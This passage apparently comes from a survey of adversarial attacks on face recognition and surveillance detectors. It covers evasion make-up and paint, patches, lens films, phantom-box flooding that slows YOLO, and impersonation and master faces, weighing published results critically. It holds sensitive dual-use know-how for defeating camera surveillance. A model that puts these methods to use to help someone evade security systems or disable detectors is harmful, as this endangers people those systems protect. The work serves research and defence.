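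With bare faces, the system identified the volunteers in 47.57% of the frames in which it found a face, so single frames can be unreliable even without an attack. Random make-up reduced the rate to 33.73%, and the calculated make-up to 1.22%. The chance that someone wearing the calculated make-up triggers an alert during a whole walk depends on how correlated the frames are. If every frame carried an independent 1.22% risk, forty frames would bring a 39% chance of at least one alert. But the average could also be this low because the system identified one of the twenty volunteers in a quarter of their frames and never identified the others. For a watchlist, the important measure is how many people walked the whole corridor without an alert, which an average over frames does not show.

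Make-up calculated for each face takes skill and preparation. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) looked for a single painted pattern of stripes or chevrons that would work on everybody. They optimised patterns on four models and tested them on ten: seven convolutional networks and three vision transformers, a newer design. They first laid the pattern over stored photographs, then used an image generator to redraw 92 photographs of 32 people as if they wore the paint. Finally, they painted 20 volunteers and took 1,120 photographs in five poses and at two distances, including some without paint and some with a random pattern.

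The table shows the share of comparisons in which each of six models correctly recognised two photographs as the same person, and the mean for all ten models.

| Model | Real faces, no paint | Real faces, random pattern | Generated pictures, strongest pattern | Real faces, strongest pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, trained on VGGFace2 | 99.5% | 90.8% | 16.2% | 48.7% |
| FaceNet, trained on CASIA-WebFace | 98.6% | 90.0% | 3.5% | 55.3% |
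| IResNet50 | 99.4% | 95.7% | 31.0% | 80.1% |
| IResNet100 | 100% | 98.4% | 11.7% | 95.0% |
| TransFace (transformer) | 100% | 97.1% | 49.7% | 90.7% |
| EdgeFace (transformer) | 100% | 98.4% | 44.2% | 94.4% |
| Mean of all ten | 99.5% | 94.9% | 26.2% | 80.2% |

The paint lost most of its effect on real skin. IResNet100 was among the models most affected in the generated pictures, but it recognised 95% of the real painted faces. From the simulation alone, one would have expected the paint to defeat all ten models.

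The pattern transferred to unseen models, though unevenly. Borsukiewicz and colleagues optimised their strongest pattern on TransFace, which still recognised the painted volunteers nine times out of ten. The recognition rate fell to 49% for the FaceNet model trained on VGGFace2, which they had not used in the optimisation. The paint's success evidently depended more on how weak the attacked model was than on whether the attacker had known the model.

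Five independent looks at these rates would nearly always catch the wearer. EdgeFace would miss a painted face all five times in about 1 case in 1.8 million, and even the weaker FaceNet model would do so in fewer than 4 cases in 100. A real watchlist might do worse, because the photographs were sharp and evenly lit, and the researchers took all pictures of a person on the same day and tuned each model's threshold to this small group. The paint lowered scores, though not always below the threshold, so a stricter threshold would let more painted faces dodge recognition. Several volunteers also said that their phones would not unlock while they wore the paint. The researchers suspect that the phones use a strict threshold, but they did not test this.

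### Following a person from camera to camera

A system can follow a person without knowing who they are. In person re-identification, software takes a picture of a person from one camera and searches the pictures from other cameras for the same person, often using clothing and build as well as the face. If one camera out of five captures a clear image of a watchlisted man's face, re-identification can attach his name to the pictures from the other four, and guards can find out where he went. To remain anonymous along the whole route, he has to defeat the face recognition at every camera or prevent the software from matching his pictures across cameras.

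Claudel, Guo and Xing (2026), in *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*, tried to prevent re-identification by pasting a calculated patch into digital pictures of pedestrians. They trained the patch generator against OSNet and also tested it on ResNet-50, which was not used in training. They measured mean average precision, which is 100% when every search returns all the right pictures ahead of all the wrong ones. The patch reduced it from 90% to 0.4% on OSNet and from 72% to 0.4% on ResNet-50. A random patch reduced it only to 75% and 68%, respectively.

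The attack was much weaker when Claudel and colleagues made it less conspicuous. A natural-looking patch reduced precision to 5% on the known network but only to 43% on the unseen one, which still returned the right person first in 87% of searches. Shrinking a patch to a third of its size raised precision from 0.3% to as much as 60%. All these patches were digital. The face paint was far less effective on skin than in simulation, so a printed patch is unlikely to come near 0.4%.

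### Why not simply cover the face?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, doubted that real attackers would go to such trouble. They objected mainly to research that allows an attacker only a tiny change to a given image, and they could not find a real system that an attacker would have to fool under this restriction. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign, for example, can put a bag over it or knock it down. The equivalent for a face would be a mask or a scarf, and Borsukiewicz and colleagues concede that covering the face would in most situations give simpler and stronger anonymity than their paint.

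Gilmer and colleagues describe a harder setting, in which a group of people banned from an area want to get any one of their members inside. Cameras look for their faces. The guards do not know what they look like, but they make sure that everyone's face is visible and watch for odd behaviour. A mask would therefore fail, but the changes to a face do not need to be subtle, because the guards have never seen the original. Any disguise will do if the result looks like a real person with a mostly uncovered face.

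A person on a watchlist may not need a disguise. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker can present unaltered inputs and hope for an ordinary error. If the system misses each banned person 10% of the time, and ten of them try independently, the chance that at least one gets in is about 65%. Making the system more accurate for everyone would reduce this risk, but hardening it against adversarial patterns would not.

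Gilmer and colleagues expect an attacker who has to pass for someone on an approved list to prefer a good prosthetic disguise to patterned glasses, since a guard may compare the match on the screen with the person at the door. This argument is weaker for a watchlist. A successful dodge produces no match for the guard to compare, so the disguise only has to avoid looking strange.

The usual reply to Gilmer and colleagues is that an inconspicuous attack has its own advantages. Guetta and colleagues note that airports often ask people to take off hats and glasses, which does not hinder an attacker wearing ordinary make-up. Sharif and colleagues designed their glasses partly for deniability. Gilmer and colleagues grant that a less noticeable attack may be easier to deny and may work for longer before anyone discovers it, but they regard these as benefits to the attacker, not requirements.

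Which side is right depends on the place. On an open street with no guards, the objection holds, and a scarf, sunglasses or a lowered head will work better than any calculated pattern. A scarf is also easy to explain in winter. The reply is stronger at a staffed entrance where everyone must show their face. A prosthetic mask can fool both the camera and the guard, but a wearer who is found out will struggle to explain it, whereas people wear make-up for many reasons. Painted stripes offer no deniability, and a guard would quickly notice them. Deniability matters more to someone who returns every week, such as a banned supporter who wants to attend a season of matches, than to someone who needs to get in only once.

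The experiments mostly support Gilmer and colleagues' further point that subtler attacks are less effective. The natural-looking patches were weak, and in the 2025 competition a plain grid of black lines over the face prevented a match 71% of the time against the winning system, far more often than the two subtler methods that the organisers also used for impersonation. The corridor study is the main evidence against this point. Its make-up looked natural and still nearly eliminated identification, but it was tested against only one model from that time. Repeating the study with a current model would be more informative than another digital test.

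### Evasion of the police or protection from surveillance

Much of the research treats the dodger as the person to protect and the watchlist as the threat, the reverse of the view taken so far. Borsukiewicz and colleagues present their paint as a privacy measure for legal protests and for civil and military parades, although the Luxembourg Army funded the work. Claudel and colleagues, supported by Bedfordshire Police, instead describe evasion as a critical risk to security systems.

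The case for the police is strongest when the watchlist is short and there is a good reason for every name, such as people wanted for violent offences or a stalker whom a court has banned from his victim's workplace. The victim depends on the system to detect him, and a pattern that hides a protester would hide the stalker just as well. Anyone who thinks a watchlist is unlawful can challenge it in court or campaign against it, whereas someone who disguises himself claims an exemption without anyone else having weighed his reasons.

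One argument for privacy is that the people under the cameras are unlikely to have a full say in how face recognition systems are built or used, as *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) points out. They usually cannot find out who is on the watchlist. They may be matched to it by mistake, and the police can keep footage and later search it against a different gallery. The authorities once learned little from a photograph of a demonstration unless an officer knew the faces, but face recognition software removes that limit. The paper also argues that defences against dodging harm some people, because a developer who makes face recognition harder to fool does so for every customer, including a government that uses it against dissidents.

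These arguments partly concern different systems. If the police use a short watchlist, a protester who is not on it has no entry to avoid matching, and the police have the stronger case, provided that someone independent can review the list. If investigators search pictures of a crowd against a gallery of driving licence photos, almost everyone in the crowd is enrolled, suspected or not. Dodging then mostly protects people in whom the police have no legitimate interest, and the case for privacy is much stronger.

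Paint that fails four times in five is of little use to a fugitive, who needs every camera to miss him, but more useful for hindering mass surveillance. If 10,000 protesters wore it and a camera photographed each of them once, the average model in the 2026 study would fail to recognise about 2,000 of them, compared with 50 without paint. EdgeFace would fail to recognise about 560. Borsukiewicz and colleagues say that they want to make mass surveillance harder and do not promise complete anonymity.

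Dodging can also protect photographs that people post online. Phantom, a method that Kim and colleagues developed at Samsung, slightly alters a portrait before its owner uploads it, to stop others from recognising the person or using the picture in a face-swap deepfake. In tests on four models not used to make the alteration, the search failed to rank the right person first for 95.0% of protected portraits on average, compared with 4% to 18% of unprotected ones, depending on the model. This may hinder someone who builds a gallery from social media, but it doesn't protect the person from a street camera because it changes only the digital picture. An alteration that works this year may also fail against a later model, since the posted photograph stays the same while recognition improves.

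Successful dodging may provoke heavier surveillance. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* describes a hypothetical escalation in which protesters put on masks, the state switches to methods that work despite masks, protesters respond with adversarial clothing and glasses, and the state moves on to recognizing irises and gait. Each step makes the next disguise harder, and the new sensors would also record people who had never tried to hide.

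## Denial of service: suppressing, flooding or delaying detections

Make-up, stickers and face paint mostly do not affect the detector. It still finds a face, and the attack lowers the score in the comparison that follows. An attacker can also target the detector itself. If the detector finds nothing, reports thousands of objects that are not there, or finishes too late, even a perfect recognition network has nothing useful to compare.

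### How a detector arrives at its boxes

Most of the experiments below are attacks on YOLO, a family of fast object detectors common in real-time systems. A YOLO model always calculates the same number of candidate boxes for images of a given size, for example 25,200 for 640 by 640 pixels. Each candidate has a position, a size, an objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains any object, and a score for each category. The software multiplies the objectness score by the best category score and discards every candidate for which the result does not exceed the confidence threshold. Fewer than a hundred candidates usually remain in ordinary street scenes.

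Several candidate boxes tend to surround the same object, so the next step, non-maximum suppression, removes duplicates. The software keeps the box with the highest score and discards any others that overlap it too much. It measures overlap as the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and a common limit is 0.45. It then repeats this with the highest-scoring box that remains, until none are left. Suppose three boxes surround a woman, with scores of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.60, and one surrounds a man a few steps away, with a score of 0.80. The software keeps the 0.90 box, discards the other two around her, and keeps the man's box, so it reports two people.

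An attacker can disrupt this process in three ways. The first is to push all of the woman's candidates below the confidence filter's threshold, so that the system does not report her. The second is to lift thousands of empty candidates above the threshold, which can make the real detections hard to find in the output. The third is to use these extra candidates to delay the output, because duplicate removal takes longer the more candidates it receives.

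### Hiding one person from the detector

In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019), Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé tried to hide people from a detector with a patterned board held in front of the body. Earlier attacks had hidden stop signs, which all look alike. Because people differ in clothing, build and pose, the researchers optimized a single pattern over photographs of many pedestrians. They knew the internals of the detector, YOLOv2, and designed the pattern to make the highest objectness score in the picture as low as possible.

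With the pattern added to the test pictures, YOLOv2 found 26.46% of the people it had found in the unaltered ones. With a patch of random noise instead, it found 87.14%, so covering part of the body explains about 13 percentage points of the loss and the calculated pattern explains the other 61. A pattern that lowered only the score for the category "person" was much less effective, and YOLOv2 still found 77.58%.

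These figures come from patches that the researchers added digitally. They also filmed people holding a printed board and report that it worked quite well if held in the right place, but they did not measure how often it worked. The pattern did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different design.

A detection rate of 26% per picture also does not make a person invisible on video. If the detector's results in forty frames were independent, the chance of it missing someone in all of them would be about 1 in 200,000, but if the results were always the same, the chance would be 74%. Software that tracks people across frames can fill in the gaps between detections. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), cites earlier work in which an attack on the detector might need a success rate above 98% to change the tracker's output.

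By the definitions used here, the person behind the board has both dodged and caused a denial of service, if the system was supposed to find them. Which term is more useful depends partly on the reader's purpose. The argument for calling it dodging is that the system still detects everyone else. The detector still draws a box around the man standing next to the board, and alarms still go off for other intruders. As after a failed match, the site's problem is that one person got past.

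For an attacker, the advantage of preventing detection over causing a failed match is that a failed match leaves data to search. The system has found and cropped the face and may have stored its embedding, so investigators can search again the next day with a lower threshold or a better algorithm. If the system stores only what its detector finds, an undetected person leaves no such data. Thys and colleagues also made the pattern on their board for pedestrians in general, so its holder could hand it to somebody else, unlike a sticker calculated for one face.

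Still, dodging at an earlier stage seems the better description when attackers hide only themselves, because the system still works for its owner in every other respect. The case for calling the attack denial of service is stronger when it hides other people as well. The missing record is a reason to keep the raw video.

### Hiding a whole class from one camera

In *The Translucent Patch* (2021), Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues moved the pattern from the object to the camera lens, where it affects everything in view. The attacker does not have to touch the objects but does need access to the camera, and the researchers suggest the supply chain as one route. They wanted to make YOLOv5 miss every stop sign while still detecting cars, people and other objects. They calculated an arrangement of faint coloured spots that lowered the confidence for stop signs, with a penalty for changing the scores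 of anything else.

For the physical test, they fixed the printed film to a webcam and pointed the webcam at a computer screen showing driving videos. The table gives the share of objects that the detector found through a clean lens and missed through the film.

| On the lens | Stop signs missed | Other objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated spots | 42.27% | 21.54% |
| Random spots | 20.57% | 19.27% |
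| Plain red film | 93.3% | 82.7% |
| Plain cyan film | 98.9% | 81.6% |

Recall for stop signs was therefore still about 58%, so the patch was far from hiding the whole class. Random spots alone produced about half of the effect. A sheet of coloured film was far more effective than either, but it hid nearly everything from the detector, which somebody would probably notice. The advantage of calculating the pattern was selectivity. Zolfi and colleagues add that with their patch the detector often found the sign only late, which leaves a car little time to react.

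The stop-sign experiments did not test whether the attack could hide people from a security camera. People vary more than stop signs, so the success rate might well be lower. Hiding people this way would still be a full denial of service, because the system would miss people who never asked to be hidden, and the attacker could be miles away. If an intruder had an accomplice treat the lens, the attack would also count as dodging.

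The lens pattern carried over to other detectors better than the board did. Zolfi and colleagues tested this digitally using average precision, which combines how many real objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right. Average precision for stop signs fell from 95% to 53% on YOLOv5, from 82% to 57% on YOLOv2, and from 94% to 55% on Faster R-CNN. They did not test random spots on YOLOv2 or Faster R-CNN, so some of the drop there may come from having any spots in the picture rather than this pattern.

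The main obstacle to attacking face detectors has long been making an attack work on systems it wasn't designed for. In *Got My "Invisibility" Patch*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report that one earlier physical attack required full knowledge of the detector, and another, aimed at unknown systems, had a low success rate. They combined several public face detectors and identified which parts of a face these rely on, expecting unfamiliar detectors to use much the same parts. Seventeen participants then wore small patches on their faces in front of four phones, a laptop and a surveillance camera that also measured body temperature. The researchers had no information about the software on these devices.

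They report that the patches stopped face detection on all three kinds of device, that hats and glasses made no difference, and that the success rate was significantly higher than those of two earlier methods. Some of the apps they tested, such as phone cameras and a beauty filter, detect faces only for convenience, and their makers had little reason to harden them. The surveillance camera is closer to a security system, but they tested only one product. These results show that it is unwise to rely on keeping the detector secret as a defence, but they are weaker evidence of how a modern, hardened camera would perform.

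### Phantom boxes and the cost of removing duplicates

A flood works in the opposite direction from the board. The attacker raises the scores of candidates that contain nothing, and these phantom boxes go on to duplicate removal. Suppose that n candidates survive the confidence filter and that no two overlap enough to count as duplicates. The software compares the best candidate with n − 1 others, the next with n − 2, and so on, which adds up to

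n(n − 1)/2 comparisons.

For 100 boxes that makes 4,950, and for 1,000 boxes 499,500. Ten times the boxes need about a hundred times the comparisons.

In *Phantom Sponges* (2022), Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues were the first to attack an object detector in this way. They first tried an existing method that increases a network's computation by activating more of its neurons, but it failed on YOLO, where most neurons are already active. They then calculated a noise pattern that an attacker could add to every frame of a video stream. The pattern was meant to create as many small phantom boxes as possible while leaving the real objects detectable, so that the attack would go unnoticed for longer. Their results on driving images show that these two aims conflict.

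| Pattern | Candidates left after the filter | Time for duplicate removal | Original objects still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 2.2 ms | 100% |
| Balanced between the two aims | 9,000 | 13 ms | 77% |
| Aimed only at delay | 19,200 | 37.1 ms | 18% |

The balanced pattern raised the total time per image by 45%. The pattern aimed only at delay cut video processing from about 40 to about 16 frames a second, but it also made the detector miss most of the real objects. Shapira and colleagues call this slowdown a 251% increase in processing time, though the increase was roughly 150%. The videos took 31 seconds instead of 12.3, about 2.5 times as long.

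By the formula, 9,000 candidates can need nearly 13,000 times as many comparisons as 80, yet duplicate removal took only six times as long. This is because graphics processors make many comparisons at once, and with few candidates most of the time goes on fixed overheads. In *Overload*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) therefore describe the time as constant up to a certain number of candidates and quadratic beyond it. In the worst case that Shapira and colleagues describe, each round removes one candidate, which gives the quadratic sum above rather than the much faster factorial growth they report.

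Chen and colleagues dropped the aim of keeping the boxes small and only maximised their number. They ran YOLOv5 on an Nvidia Jetson NX, a small computer of the kind that operators install near a camera. The attack raised the median time per image from 16.4 to 217.8 milliseconds, and about 24,000 of the 25,200 possible candidates passed the filter. The researchers then varied the overlap limit, so that duplicate removal discarded nearly all the boxes in one test and none in another, but the median time stayed between 200 and 245 milliseconds. Processing time therefore depends mainly on the number of boxes that enter duplicate removal, and hardly on how many it keeps.

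In a continuous run on the same device, the average time per frame rose from 23 to 230 milliseconds, and the frame rate fell from 43.5 to 4.3 frames a second. When only a quarter of the images carried an attack, the rate fell to 12.3 frames a second. On three more powerful graphics processors, the attack made the system about three to six times slower.

Both studies assume that the attacker knows the model and can change the digital image after the camera captures it. Such an attacker could also cut the video or replace it with an old recording, so flooding is useful mainly if it looks like a technical fault. Gu and colleagues describe attempts to attack without access to the digital image by projecting patterns into the scene. One of these studies reports delays of up to 8.1 seconds, and another reports an average delay of 2.5 seconds. Both concern the cameras of self-driving cars.

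An independent re-test discussed in the survey had less alarming results. Monteuuis and colleagues ran four published attacks, including Phantom Sponges and Overload, against 15 YOLO models, and the attacks did not carry over from one version or size of YOLO to another. They also calculated that these models cannot produce enough boxes for duplicate removal on a graphics processor to use up a time budget of 100 to 500 milliseconds. This is hard to reconcile with the 230 milliseconds that Chen and colleagues measured on the Jetson, although the small device and particular implementation may explain the difference. On an ordinary processor, the delay can reach 2 seconds for YOLOv5, which passes on up to 25,000 candidates, but stays below half a second for YOLOv8, which passes on at most 8,000.

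An attack meant to slow a detector by flooding it with candidates can suppress detections instead. When Shapira and colleagues applied a pattern calculated for YOLOv5 to YOLOv3 and YOLOv4, duplicate removal took no longer than usual. But only about 10 candidates passed the filter in YOLOv3 and about 5 in YOLOv4, and the models found just 10% and 5% of the original objects, respectively. This is presumably because such strong noise spoils the image for any detector it does not fool in the planned way.

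### When a slower model becomes a failed system

A camera that delivers ten frames a second gives the system 100 milliseconds to process each one. If processing normally takes 80 milliseconds, an attack that adds 45% raises this to 116, so the system can process only about 8.6 frames a second and has to drop about 14% of the camera's frames. If processing normally takes 50 milliseconds, the same attack raises it to 72.5. The system then loses no frames, and each result arrives 22.5 milliseconds later, a delay no guard would notice.

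Gu and colleagues put this into a formula. Let f be the share of the normal processing time that the attacked stage takes up, and A the factor by which the attack slows that stage. If the stages run one after another, the whole system slows down by a factor of

1 + f(A − 1).

Suppose duplicate removal takes 10% of the normal time. To reach the limit of 100 milliseconds, the attacker must slow this stage by a factor of 3.5 in the system that normally takes 80 milliseconds, and by a factor of 11 in the one that takes 50. A large slowdown of one stage can therefore have little effect on the whole system's speed. One attack on the software that tracks objects for a self-driving car slowed the tracking stage by a factor of about 454 on average, but the complete camera system by a factor of only 28.

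Losing 14% of the frames is not yet a security failure either. A man in view for four seconds would appear in 34 processed frames instead of 40, and the system loses very little because neighbouring frames are so alike. Even at 4.3 frames a second, it would process about 17 frames of him. For a corridor camera, the phantom boxes and missed objects are likely to matter more than the delay.

The delay accumulates if the system keeps every frame and processes them in order. A frame arrives every 100 milliseconds but takes 116 to process, so the system falls 16 milliseconds further behind with each one. After a minute the picture on the guard's screen is about 8 seconds old, and after ten minutes about 83 seconds. If the attack stops after the first minute, 83 frames are waiting. The system can then process 12.5 frames a second while 10 arrive, so it needs another 33 seconds to catch up.

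Phantom boxes in one frame similarly create extra work for a tracker in later frames. The tracker keeps following objects for a while after they disappear, and it compares each new detection with every object it is following. In one experiment that Gu and colleagues report, the average number of tracked objects rose from about 20 to nearly 1,700, and the tracking time rose from 3.3 to 140 milliseconds.

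Recognition after detection can take even longer. If software takes 5 milliseconds to calculate an embedding for each phantom face, 300 of them add 1.5 seconds to the processing of a single frame. The closest measurement in the survey is for person re-identification, which took 10.85 of the tracking stage's 10.94 seconds under attack.

An attack on one camera can also slow down others that share its computer. A server that handles 20 cameras at ten frames a second each and spends 4 milliseconds on each frame is busy 80% of the time. If an attack makes one camera's frames take six times as long, the server is fully occupied. If they take ten times as long, the server needs 1.16 seconds to process each second of video, and all 20 cameras fall behind. Gu and colleagues cite a cloud service on which an attack only about doubled demand, but because the service was already near capacity, the slowest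 responses to ordinary users took 2 to 13 times as long.

Operators often limit the processing time or the number of boxes, which prevents endless delay but can lose detections or whole frames instead. If the system keeps only the 300 boxes with the highest scores, enough phantoms with higher scores than a real intruder will push the intruder off the list. A time limit can make the software abandon the frame, and Chen and colleagues point out that when images are processed in batches, one slow image may cause the software to skip the rest of the batch. In one test from the survey, a system with several such protections could avoid a collapse in speed only by discarding 96.7% of its data.

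The harm from a late or missing detection depends on how the owner's system responds. In a driving simulation, the tracking attack caused a crash in about 95% of runs, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks. Gu and colleagues note that if a car were programmed to stop safely when its perception fell behind, a similar delay would have caused a loss of service instead of a collision. Security cameras can generally tolerate longer delays than cars can. An alert that comes a second late still arrives while the man is in the corridor, but one that comes a minute late may not.

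### Detectors without duplicate removal

Some newer detectors, including YOLOv10 and the DETR family, learn to produce a single box per object and need no duplicate removal. This avoids the quadratic growth in running time, which now hardly depends on the image's content. Phantom objects are still possible. In *Steal Now and Attack Later*, their follow-up to Overload, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) produced them on DETR, several other detectors and Google's commercial image service without knowing how any of these worked. The average attack cost less than a dollar. They counted the extra objects but did not measure whether the services became slower.

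The delay can then arise after detection. In the TrackFlood experiment described by Gu and colleagues, phantom objects left the running time of three such detectors within 1% of normal but overloaded the tracker that received their output. With a moderate image disturbance, the whole system took up to 1.47 times as long but still met its limit of 33 milliseconds per frame. With a much stronger disturbance and a different tracker, it took up to 13.5 times as long and missed the limit every time.

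A detector of this kind often has a fixed maximum output, for example 300 objects, which limits flooding. The detector with that maximum was hard to flood in sparse scenes but caused the worst overload in crowded ones. Replacing the detector therefore removes one computationally heavy step, but the owner still has to check how many objects the next step can handle.

### Silent and visible failure

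A failure is silent if the output looks like normal operation, and visible if the operator can see from the output that something is wrong. Suppression tends to be silent, because the list of detections is empty whether a corridor is empty or has an undetected man in it. A frozen picture or a screen full of boxes is visible to anyone who looks at it.

Suppressed detections are easier to notice in places that are normally busy. Suppose one person passes a station entrance every ten seconds on average, and people arrive independently. Two minutes without a detection would happen by chance about 6 times in a million, so a camera that suddenly reports nobody is obviously faulty. In a storeroom corridor where one person passes every hour on average, an hour without detections occurs 37% of the time and would not raise suspicion. Coloured film over the lens could go unnoticed there for a long time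 if nobody looks at the picture. Hiding a single person is hard to notice almost everywhere, because a count of 599 visitors instead of 600 looks normal.

The selective lens pattern falls in between. The system still detects most other objects, so it seems to work, and an operator would have to notice that detections of one category had become rarer.

Flooding, by contrast, is easy to notice. In the Overload experiment, an attacked image typically had more than 2,000 boxes, compared with about three in a clean one. Even if the detector had still found all three real objects, they would have made up only about one box in 750. Shapira and colleagues suggest, as future work, removing the phantom boxes from the final output to make their attack harder to notice. A visible failure lets the owner send a guard or switch to another camera, but it can also suit an attacker who wants the guards busy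 or the system switched off. It may take effect at once, whereas a silent failure is most useful to an attacker who needs it to last.

Delay can belong to either group. A guard cannot tell a ten-second-old picture from a live one unless the screen shows the time or the guard can see the place directly. Gu and colleagues warn that some attacks leave the detections unchanged and only increase the computation they require, so an operator who monitors only accuracy would not notice the attack.

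### Refusing legitimate users

An attacker may also leave a system running but make it reject people it should accept. The attacker may degrade images until they fail the quality check, lower genuine users' scores below the match threshold, or trigger a protective measure that affects everyone.

The damage can grow quickly where people queue. Suppose 300 employees arrive at a door over half an hour, one every six seconds, and the system takes five seconds for each. If half of them need a second attempt, the average rises to 7.5 seconds. The last employee then waits about seven and a half minutes, even though the system admits nobody wrongly and eventually accepts every employee.

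Gu and colleagues measured how a defence against flooding can itself deny service to legitimate users. Small devices sent images they could not classify with confidence to a shared server, and an attacker flooded the server through many false identities. Limiting the total number of requests from unknown senders cut the time within which 99% of ordinary requests finished from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds, but it also raised the share of legitimate unknown senders that the server rejected from 2.8% to 52.1%. The survey mentions that an attacker may also deliberately trigger refusals in software that declines to answer when it cannot verify a result. A face recognition gate that refuses anyone whose image looks suspicious could be open to the same abuse, although the survey gives no test of one.

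Refusals are hard to recognise as an attack because each one looks like normal operation. If 1% of genuine attempts normally fail, about 3 of the 300 employees have to try again on an ordinary morning. If 30 had to, something would have changed, but the cause could also be a dirty lens, low winter sun or a faulty software update. The log would record only that 30 people did not match, and the entries would be the same if they were intruders.

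## Impersonation: being matched to an enrolled person

An intruder who tries to pass for an employee may also leave a series of failed attempts in the log. If one succeeds, the log records it as an ordinary entry under the employee's name.

### One person, anyone enrolled, or many people

A thief who wants to use a stolen passport or phone has to match its owner. An intruder at an office door that searches a gallery of 300 employees can enter as any of them. Someone with fifty stolen phones would like one face that matches as many of the owners as possible, particularly if he doesn't know what they look like. In the notation used earlier, with x for the attacker's image, t for the threshold and s for the similarity score, the aims are:

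| Aim | Condition | Where it suits the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Match one chosen person b | s(x, b) ≥ t | A 1:1 check, such as a passport gate or a phone |
| Match anyone enrolled | s(x, g) ≥ t for at least one other person g in the gallery | A 1:N door |
| Match many people with one face | s(x, g) ≥ t for as many people g as possible | Many separate 1:1 checks, or a door whose gallery the attacker doesn't know |

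A larger gallery makes a stranger more likely to match someone without trying. It also helps an intruder who is willing to change his appearance, because he has more targets to choose from. Suppose that strangers' scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The employee most like the intruder will typically score about 0.28 in a gallery of 300 and about 0.41 in a gallery of 30,000. If the threshold is 0.50 at both sites, his disguise has to add 0.22 at the small site but only 0.09 at the large one.

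A careful owner would set a higher threshold for a larger gallery. Holding false matches to 1% of strangers takes a threshold of about 0.40 for 300 people and 0.50 for 30,000. A disguise then has to add 0.12 to the intruder's score with the smaller gallery and 0.09 with the larger, so the larger gallery hardly helps. It even hinders an intruder who has to match one chosen employee, because the average target still scores 0 and the threshold is higher. Relatives and look-alikes keep real scores from following a neat bell curve, but a large gallery mainly helps an intruder who can match anyone, and mainly when the owner hasn't raised the threshold.

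### Why a chosen face is hard to reach

In a closed-set classifier that knows 2,622 people, a dodger can be mistaken for any of 2,621 others, while an impersonator must be mistaken for one in particular. The difference is far greater in a system that compares embeddings. *Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026) estimates that four open-source models reach a false match rate of 1 in a million at cosine similarities between 0.52 and 0.55. If embeddings of 512 numbers pointed in all directions equally often, a random one would score 0.52 or more against a given person less than once in 10^36 tries. The actual rate is as high as one in a million because real faces resemble one another, but the region around a chosen person is still very small. An impersonator has to reach that region, whereas a dodger can move in almost any direction. An impersonator who scores 0.45 is rejected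 just as one who scores 0 is.

Shen, Yu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World* that an impersonator's attack may not need to be inconspicuous, because there may be nobody watching when a person unlocks a phone or a car, or pays in an unstaffed shop.

The difficulty also depends on who is imitating whom. In 2020, Li, Khalil and colleagues, a team led from the University of California, Riverside, measured this on a large scale in *Measurement-driven Security Analysis of Imperceptible Impersonation Attacks*. They altered digital photographs of celebrities until a known network, VGG-Face, identified each as another celebrity. They recorded the typical change per pixel on a scale of 0 to 255, where changes above about 2 were easy to see.

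With a limit of 2, photographs of the actress Abbie Cornish could pass for 58% of the other people in the dataset, those of the actor Aaron Yoo for 17.7%, and those of the composer A. R. Rahman for 6.5%. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because the dataset contains more white people than people of other races. With a stricter limit of 1.5, young white men could pass for other young white men in 25.65% of cases, compared with 10.4% for randomly chosen pairs. Differences in skin colour hindered impersonation more than differences in age or sex did.

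A single alteration rarely worked on several photographs of the same attacker. At a limit of 2, the success rate was 39.9% when the alteration had to work on one photograph, 2.28% for two and 0.6% for three. Requiring a match in several frames taken from different angles could therefore make this kind of attack much harder.

Li and colleagues also tested 10,000 of the altered images on a second network, AlexNet. It matched none of them to the intended victim but misidentified most of them, so the same images would often have worked for dodging. They concluded that checking each face with more than one network makes such attacks almost infeasible. That conclusion was reasonable for small changes to existing photographs, but it was based on older closed-set classifiers, and attackers have since found other ways to construct a face.

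### Master faces: the claim

A master face is a face image that matches a large share of the population. The idea came from fingerprints. Small sensors, such as those on phones, capture only part of a fingerprint, and a partial print is more likely to resemble somebody else's.

A master face can match hundreds of people only if the network has placed many of their embeddings close together, with the master face's own embedding in the middle of them. If the embeddings of all strangers were exactly at right angles to one another, the squares of one face's similarities to them could add up to at most 1. At a threshold of 0.52, a face could then match no more than three people, since 4 × 0.52² is 1.08.

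Friedlander, Shmelkin and Wolf searched computer-generated faces for the ones that matched the most people in *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (2022). They report that a single face sometimes matched more than 20% of the people in Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a widely used collection of photographs. Nine faces together matched between 6% and 60%, depending on the recognition system. They generally used a threshold with a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 1,000. At that threshold, an ordinary face would match about 0.1% of people, and nine ordinary faces together about 0.9%.

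### The doubt: an ordinary impostor with the same number of tries

*On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues, 2022) had already cast doubt on an earlier version of this work. It tested master faces published by two research groups on six newer models. At an FMR of 1 in 1,000, each face matched between 0.01% and 0.31% of people on average, compared with the 17% to 22% the original researchers had reported for people whose photographs they had not used to make the faces. On the newer models, the master faces' scores looked much like those of ordinary strangers.

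The right baseline for a master face is a zero-effort impostor, the standards' term for a stranger who presents an unaltered face. With Q attempts, each using a different face, the probability that at least one succeeds is about Q × FMR. If master faces succeed no more often in the same number of attempts, they add nothing to the risk that the owner accepted when choosing the threshold.

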